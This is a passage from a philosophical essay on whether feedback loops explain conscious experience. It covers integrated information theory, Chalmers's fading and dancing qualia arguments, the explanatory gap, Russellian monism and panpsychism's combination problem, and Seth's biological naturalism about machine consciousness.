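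This is a strong reason to reject illusionism if it says that nobody ever feels anything, but a much weaker one if it denies only that feelings have the special nature philosophers attribute to them. Frankish suggests defining the properties of experience neutrally, as whatever we refer to when we say what our experiences are like. A physicalist can accept that these properties exist. But then there is again something it is like to be Mary, and we can ask whether the right feedback guarantees it.

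### Can a duplicate share a brain's causal structure and lack experience?

Integrated information theory gives an unusually definite answer because it identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects. If it is right about this, a chip whose parts affected one another as Mary's neurons do could not be a zombie, whatever it was made of. A feedforward duplicate or a simulation on an ordinary computer could still be a zombie.

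The table compares this view with some others on whether a copy of Mary with no experience is possible, in the widest sense of the word.

| View | Copy performs the same computations | Copy has the same causal structure | Copy is physically identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers's dualism | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Physicalism that requires living tissue | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
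| Integrated information theory | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Functionalism about computations | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

IIT's supporters therefore have to resist the adapted argument when F describes a complete cause-effect structure. Their best option is to deny that conceivability implies possibility, as Loar and Papineau do. They can't call the first premise incoherent, because people readily conceive of such a structure without experience, and nothing in its definition mentions experience. If they take this option, the identity between experience and the structure would be like that of water and H2O in that we couldn't discover it by reflection alone. But the water case is easy to understand because something else could have had water's appearance, and the identity IIT proposes would lack this feature.

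IIT starts from experience, and its first axiom is that experience exists. This rules out illusionism, but it doesn't guarantee that every system with the structure IIT infers has an experience. Mary can be certain that she has an experience, but she can't infer from this whether the chip has one.

A supporter can still say that the identity is the best explanation of the evidence from people, and that we should accept its consequences for duplicates. The zombie argument doesn't refute the identity unless conceivability implies possibility. But experiments can't distinguish the identity from a law of nature that connects the structure to the experience.

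## If feedback always accompanied experience, would it explain it?

Suppose researchers somehow found that every system with a certain kind of feedback has experience and that nothing else does. We would then know whether any given system is conscious, including the grids, chips and unfolded brains that theories now disagree about. How much we understood would depend on whether the link between feedback and experience was a mere correlation, a basic law of nature or an identity.

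### Correlates and laws

A correlate is useful for prediction. A doctor could scan a patient who couldn't speak, find the right feedback and conclude that she was conscious. But a falling barometer also predicts a storm, and it doesn't explain the storm, because pushing the needle down by hand wouldn't cause one.

A law supports claims about what would happen if things were different. If it is a law that signals from V5 to V1 produce the experience of motion, Mary would stop seeing the protesters move when those signals stopped, and would see them move again when a device restored the signals. Together with the facts about her brain, the law would also explain why she is having this experience and not another. Physicists explain the tides similarly, using the law of gravity and the positions of the Moon and the Sun.

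The law linking feedback to experience would remain unexplained. Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, call such laws "epistemically primitive", meaning that no more basic truths imply them. Physical facts would explain experience only when combined with this law. Explanations in physics also end in laws that nobody can derive from anything else, so this isn't a fatal objection. But those laws concern simple quantities such as mass and charge. It would be very odd for a law about signals between two areas of the visual cortex to be basic, so we should expect it to follow from a simpler law that we haven't found.

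### Replacing neurons one at a time

The best-known argument for a law of this general kind is in Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.) Chalmers defends the principle of organizational invariance, which holds that any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experiences. A description of a functional organisation lists the system's parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the earlier states of the others and on outside inputs. It therefore includes the feedback between the parts but not what they are made of.

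The argument starts by assuming the opposite and then draws out the consequences.

1. Suppose our laws of nature allow a silicon copy of a person, with the same functional organisation, that has no experience.
2. We can then imagine a series of systems between the person and the copy. In the first, a chip replaces one neuron and sends out the same signals in response to the same inputs. In the next, chips replace two neighbouring neurons, and so on until no neurons are left. Every system in the series has the same organisation and behaves in the same way.
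3. The first system has experience and the last has none, so experience must either vanish suddenly somewhere in the series or fade gradually.
4. If it vanishes suddenly, swapping one neuron for a chip and back again could switch a whole field of experience off and on. No known basic law has a jump like that.
5. If it fades, somewhere in the middle is a system that Chalmers calls Joe. Joe is watching a basketball game. He says that the players' shirts are bright red, and he judges that they look bright red to him, but he experiences only a pale pink. He is rational and attentive, yet wrong about almost everything he experiences.
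6. Both outcomes are very implausible, so the supposition is probably false.

Chalmers offers this as a plausibility argument, not a proof. He admits that experience fades when people fall asleep, but their functioning changes too, and they don't go on believing they are wide awake. Some blind people insist they can see, but their reasoning is impaired, and Joe's is not.

John Searle thought that someone in Joe's position might realise in horror, as the chips spread, that he was going blind, and want to cry out while his voice calmly reported seeing a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could produce these thoughts, because the remaining neurons do what they always did and the chips do what the missing neurons would have done.

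The step about sudden disappearance is weaker than it looks. Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, warn against assuming that abrupt changes always need abrupt causes. Chalmers allows that a small cause can have a large effect, but argues that if the underlying laws are continuous, there will still be intermediate cases. Even if he is right, a steep transition might leave very few systems like Joe. Integrated information theory implies some abrupt changes, since a set of units stops being a complex as soon as an overlapping set scores slightly higher.

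A second argument avoids this problem. Suppose a silicon copy sees blue where the person sees red. If we replace the brain a tenth at a time, at least one step must change the colour noticeably, because ten unnoticeable changes couldn't turn red into blue. We install the silicon circuit for that step in the person's head as a backup, with a switch. Each flip changes the colour the person sees in the apple on the desk from red to blue or back. Yet the person, who is looking at the apple, notices nothing, because every signal to the rest of the brain stays the same. Chalmers calls this case "dancing qualia" and finds it even harder to accept than Joe's.

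Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, does not think it absurd that introspection might well miss a real change in experience if what reaches the front of the brain is exactly the same before and after the switch. I think this is a serious objection. We have good evidence that attentive people notice large changes in their experience, but all of it comes from brains in which such changes go with changes in function. That evidence may not apply to the switch, which would change experience without changing function.

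### What the argument implies for feedback

Chalmers can accept both this argument and the zombie argument, because replacing neurons concerns only what is possible under our laws of nature. He calls his position nonreductive functionalism because functional organisation guarantees experience in our world but isn't identical to it. He says this link is not basic enough to be a fundamental law and should eventually follow from one.

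The argument supports tying experience to feedback only if "feedback" means part of a functional organisation. Chalmers extends the series by replacing neurons with tiny people who pass on the same signals. The people then take over one another's jobs until one person does them all, recording the state of every neuron on paper. Chalmers thinks the whole system has the original experiences if the marks on the paper still depend on one another in the right way. IIT's supporters would have to say that experience shrinks or disappears along the way, because the physical parts no longer act on one another as neurons do, so they have to accept a case like Joe's.

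Lamme's followers may also have to accept a case like Joe's, that of the patient with the one-way auditory implant. Chalmers's principle doesn't directly cover her, because the lost loops were part of her fine-grained organisation. But if she says the rain sounds beautiful and has no experience of sound, she is as wrong about her experience as Joe is about his. Anyone who finds Joe implausible should find her implausible too. One could reply that a brain made entirely of such implants might no longer form judgements at all, so nobody would be mistaken. That reply is reasonable for a giant lookup table, but not for a woman who has lost only a few loops.

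### If experience simply is feedback

An identity between feedback and experience would seem to explain more than a law linking them, because they would be the same thing. Water is H2O, so it is confused to ask why water appears wherever there is H2O. If experience is a certain kind of feedback, it may be just as confused to ask why that feedback gives rise to experience.

Joseph Levine pointed out in 1983 that if scientists told us that pain is the firing of certain nerve fibres, we would still want to know why the firing feels like that, or like anything. He called this the explanatory gap. The usual explanation is that someone who knew all the physical facts could work out that water is H2O, but not that anyone was in pain.

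Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker denied in 1999 that the water case works this way. They argued that we can't deduce truths about water from the physical facts by reasoning alone either, yet nobody concludes that water is mysterious. Scientists accept that water is H2O because this makes sense of the evidence. In *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?* (2010), Papineau defends a similar view and asks what deducing an identity is supposed to explain that accepting it on evidence would not. He argues that deduction couldn't explain the identity itself, because a thing could not have failed to be itself. For example, we can ask why Samuel Clemens had a second name, but not why he was Mark Twain. We don't need deduction to learn why we should believe the identity, because we can learn this from observation. Nor do we need it to explain how water or pain behaves, because an identity established by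 experiment explains that just as well.

Papineau concludes that the explanatory gap is an illusion produced by a dualist intuition. He argues that even after we say pain is identical to the activity of nerve fibres, we still think of it as something extra, so we ask why the fibres produce it.

Chalmers and Jackson reply that an identity may have no deeper cause and still need support from other facts. Someone who knew everything about DNA's role in reproduction could deduce that genes are DNA. Similarly, if someone accepts that Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn*, published under the name "Mark Twain" and is the source of our use of that name, there is no further fact for them to deny by saying that Twain never existed. By contrast, someone can apparently know everything about Mary's feedback loops and still sensibly wonder whether she feels anything.

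Papineau offers "today is Tuesday" as an identity that we couldn't deduce from the physical facts but that leaves no gap. Chalmers and Jackson can handle this example because they add information about who the thinker is and when they are thinking, like a "you are here" mark on a map. Papineau also doubts that "water" has enough descriptive meaning for anyone to deduce that it is H2O. That disagreement, about how words get their meanings, is harder to settle.

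If Chalmers and Jackson are right, an identity between experience and feedback would work in explanations just like a law. We would infer it from correlations and use it to predict experiences, but have no explanation of why it held. In *Response to Papineau* (1996), a letter to the *Times Literary Supplement*, Chalmers wrote that we would still want a detailed theory of how each brain state feels and whether a computer feels anything. According to the *London Review of Books*' review of Papineau's earlier book *Thinking about Consciousness*, we can see at once how being water might consist in being H2O, but many people find it unintelligible that a feeling could consist in a brain process.

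I think Papineau is right that if two things are identical, there is no further fact about why they go together. But we would need a reason to believe that they are identical and not merely linked by a law. His reason is that experiences have physical effects. If every movement of Mary's hand has a sufficient physical cause, her pain can help to move it only by being physical. This is a good reason to identify her pain with something physical, but it doesn't favour feedback over broadcasting, chemistry or anything else in the causal chain.

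### IIT's explanatory identity

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* proposes an "explanatory identity" between an experience and the cause-effect structure of a complex. Every feature of how an experience feels is supposed to correspond to a feature of the structure, with nothing added to make them fit. IIT's proponents have used this to explain why space feels extended, and are working on why time feels as if it flows.

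This claim is more informative than the statement that pain is the firing of certain fibres. If it were correct, we could work out from a brain's causal structure why one experience differs from another. But even a perfect match between causal structure and experience could reflect only a law linking the two, and it would not show why a structure of causes and effects feels like anything.

It is also unclear in IIT which side of the identity explains the other, since an explanation normally runs in one direction and an identity holds equally in both. Signorelli, Cea and Prentner (2026), in *We need to explain subjective experience*, point out that IIT's proponents treat experience as what exists most fundamentally and define physical existence by what a conscious observer can detect and manipulate, yet also want to account for experience in physical terms. The paper notes that, in IIT, physical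 mechanisms "account" for experience but don't "give rise" to it. It recommends that IIT's proponents consider other kinds of explanation, including mathematical ones.

On this reading, IIT starts with experience and describes what it looks like from outside. That is a coherent project, but it isn't meant to explain how feedback turns something without experience into something with it, which is what people usually hope a theory of feedback will explain.

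### Only more structure

Chalmers has a general argument, with three premises, that no account of this kind could explain consciousness. The first premise is that physical descriptions cover only structure and dynamics, that is, how things are arranged and how the arrangement changes. The second is that we can deduce only more truths about structure and dynamics from truths of that kind. The third is that truths about consciousness are not truths about structure and dynamics.

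We can deduce from the wiring of the small loop between units B and C, for example, that a single pulse will keep the two units switching on alternately. We might deduce that a larger network can count, recognise faces or describe its own states. These are all facts about arrangement and change, and however much detail we add, it never seems to follow that the network feels something.

In *Russellian Monism or Nagelian Monism?*, Stoljar objects that the argument's force depends on what "structure" means. He considers three definitions and contends that the argument fails on each. He wants to leave open the possibility that a future physics will explain experience in terms of ordinary physical properties we don't yet know about.

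On the simplest definition, structural truths are truths about relations. This definition makes the second premise false, because the relations between points in a region of space imply the region's shape, which is not a relation. The third premise also looks false, since some truths about consciousness are relational, for example that one pain is more intense than another.

The philosopher Derk Pereboom suggested a better definition, which also counts a property as structural if a thing has it only because of how its parts are related. A brain's shape may be such a property, even though it belongs to the brain itself. On this definition, the third premise is that experience involves properties that do *not* depend in this way on relations among parts. Stoljar's example is feeling as if one is touching velvet. This feeling might depend on relations among parts, as a shape does, or it might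 not. Introspection doesn't reveal which, so the premise relies on an assumption that nobody has established.

Chalmers later defined structural truths as those that can be stated using only words for space and time, laws, mathematics and logic. Stoljar argues that this conflicts with Chalmers's view that spatial words refer to whatever normally causes our spatial experiences. If they do, a statement in purely "structural" language can imply that there are experiences.

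Roelofs (2018), in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space*, answers this last objection. The implication depends on comparing the world we are describing with the actual one, where our experiences give spatial words their meaning. Roelofs therefore restricts the premise so that structural facts about a possible world alone imply nothing about experience in that same world. To show that the restriction isn't arbitrary, he imagines naming a shape after the happy tortoises that most often have it. We could then say that, in some other world, the shape belongs to whatever it most often belongs to in ours. This statement sounds purely geometric and implies that the other world contains happy tortoises, but nobody would conclude from it that shapes explain happiness.

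Roelofs's reply seems to succeed, but it doesn't address the velvet objection, which is the one that matters when the argument is about feedback. We don't have to decide whether physics as a whole describes only structure, because a description of which parts act on which is structural on any reasonable definition. Alter and Pereboom argue that even the general argument doesn't need the claim that physics is purely structural. The remaining dispute is over whether experience is a kind of structure. People who think it obviously isn't will find that the argument explains why feedback seems to leave something out, while those who think it might be will want a reason that doesn't rest on the same impression.

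### Putting experience into the basic parts

Russellian monists take the argument to show that we have been looking for experience in the wrong place. They trace it to the intrinsic properties that underlie what physics describes, as Alter and Coleman explain in *Russellian Physicalism and Protophenomenal Properties*. Some are panpsychists, who think these properties are themselves very simple experiences. Others think the properties are not experiences but can combine to form one.

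If panpsychism is true, feedback only has to organise experience that is already there, not produce it. But this creates the combination problem of explaining how many small experiences could make up one large, unified experience. William James raised this difficulty with his example of twelve men, each thinking of one word. Kant argued similarly that thoughts spread among different beings never add up to a whole thought. Even if every particle in Mary's brain had a faint experience, it wouldn't follow that anyone saw the light while hearing the song.

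Roelofs (2016) proposes in *The unity of consciousness, within subjects and between subjects* that the experiences of different subjects could be phenomenally unified. If the experiences of Mary's parts were unified in this way, that unity could be what makes her own experience one whole.

The most precise objection starts from the claim that if two experiences are unified, some further experience includes both. Some subject must have this larger experience, and that subject also has the two smaller ones. If each experience can belong to only one subject, the subjects we started with were one subject all along. Roelofs avoids this conclusion by allowing subjects to share experiences, so Mary and her left hemisphere might both have a single feeling in her right hand. This probably limits the proposal to subjects that overlap, as a whole and its parts do, so it doesn't imply that Mary could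 share an experience with her passenger.

It is hard to imagine what this would be like for one of the parts, whose experience would be joined to experiences it didn't have. Roelofs compares it to perceiving an object with a hidden side. Someone looking at the front of a mug is aware of the back being there, though they can't see it. A part might be aware in a similar way that its experience belonged to something larger. The comparison makes the idea only a little easier to grasp, because the hidden side of a mug isn't another experience.

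If Roelofs is right, combination is possible. We would still need to know *when* it happens, and feedback is an obvious candidate. But Mary and her passenger also affect each other when they talk, and they remain two subjects. A panpsychist would have to explain why signals between neurons unify experiences when signals between people do not. IIT's rule about the highest φₛ would give an answer, but the panpsychist would then need to explain why that rule is true. So if the basic parts already have experience, we no longer have to explain why feedback comes with any experience, but we do have to explain why it unifies experiences. Nobody has explained this yet, though it may be easier because the parts and the whole both involve experience.

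### Mapping without explaining

Chandaria and colleagues propose to set all this aside and work on the mapping problem of which features of a system go with which experiences. They think physicalists and dualists are not the only ones who can work on it. Panpsychists could learn how simple experiences have to be organised to form a rich one. Even illusionists can take part by asking which mechanisms make us think we have experiences.

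The condition that there is a mapping for us to discover excludes the view of some dualists that no laws connect mind and body, and the view that the connection is real but beyond human understanding. It also excludes the view that which systems are subjects is a brute fact. It excludes epiphenomenalism too, because experiences without effects would leave no evidence. Chandaria and colleagues claim only that we couldn't assess machines for consciousness if one of these views were true, not that the views are false.

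The proposal openly gives up on explaining why there is any experience. A less obvious weakness is that a mapping might exist without our being able to discover all of it, as the unfolding argument suggests is the case when we have to choose between feedback and the functions it performs. Assuming that a mapping is discoverable doesn't tell us how to discover it in such a case. Chandaria and colleagues sensibly handle this uncertainty by assigning probabilities to rival views, but those probabilities depend on the kind of philosophical judgements the proposal was meant to avoid.

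### Life instead of loops

The mapping may lead to something other than feedback. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth argues that consciousness depends on being alive. He defines biological naturalism as the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He does not claim that life involves a special force or must be based on carbon.

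Seth begins by questioning whether computation is enough for consciousness. In Alan Turing's standard sense, a computation depends on the order of its steps but not on how long they take. Brains, however, contain electrical fields that vary continuously, chemicals that spread freely between cells, and processes whose exact timing may matter. A computer can approximate many of these but usually can't reproduce them exactly. Some biological functions, such as digestion and metabolism, also require particular material properties. If consciousness is like them, a program with all of Mary's feedback loops would not be conscious, just as a program that models digestion does not digest food. Seth doesn't claim that this proves conscious machines are impossible. He thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

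Chalmers's silicon series looks like a problem for this view, because Joe's chips are not alive. Seth could accept that Joe's experience fades, or he could deny that any chip could do everything a neuron does, in which case there would be no functional copy. Chalmers concedes that his principle doesn't apply to a system that fails to copy the organisation. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, observes that the principle could be true even if only systems with neurons and similar cells could be conscious, because the laws of nature might prevent other materials from having the right organisation. So Chalmers and Seth may disagree partly about what silicon can do.

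Seth ties consciousness to life, so he gives up the hope that we could tell from a wiring diagram or a program whether a system is conscious. He also needs to say which living processes matter, since he allows that some living things may have no experience. The argument about structure applies to biology too, because a description of metabolism also describes how parts are arranged and how they change. The evidence doesn't clearly favour life over feedback loops, since every creature that we are confident is conscious is alive and has feedback loops.
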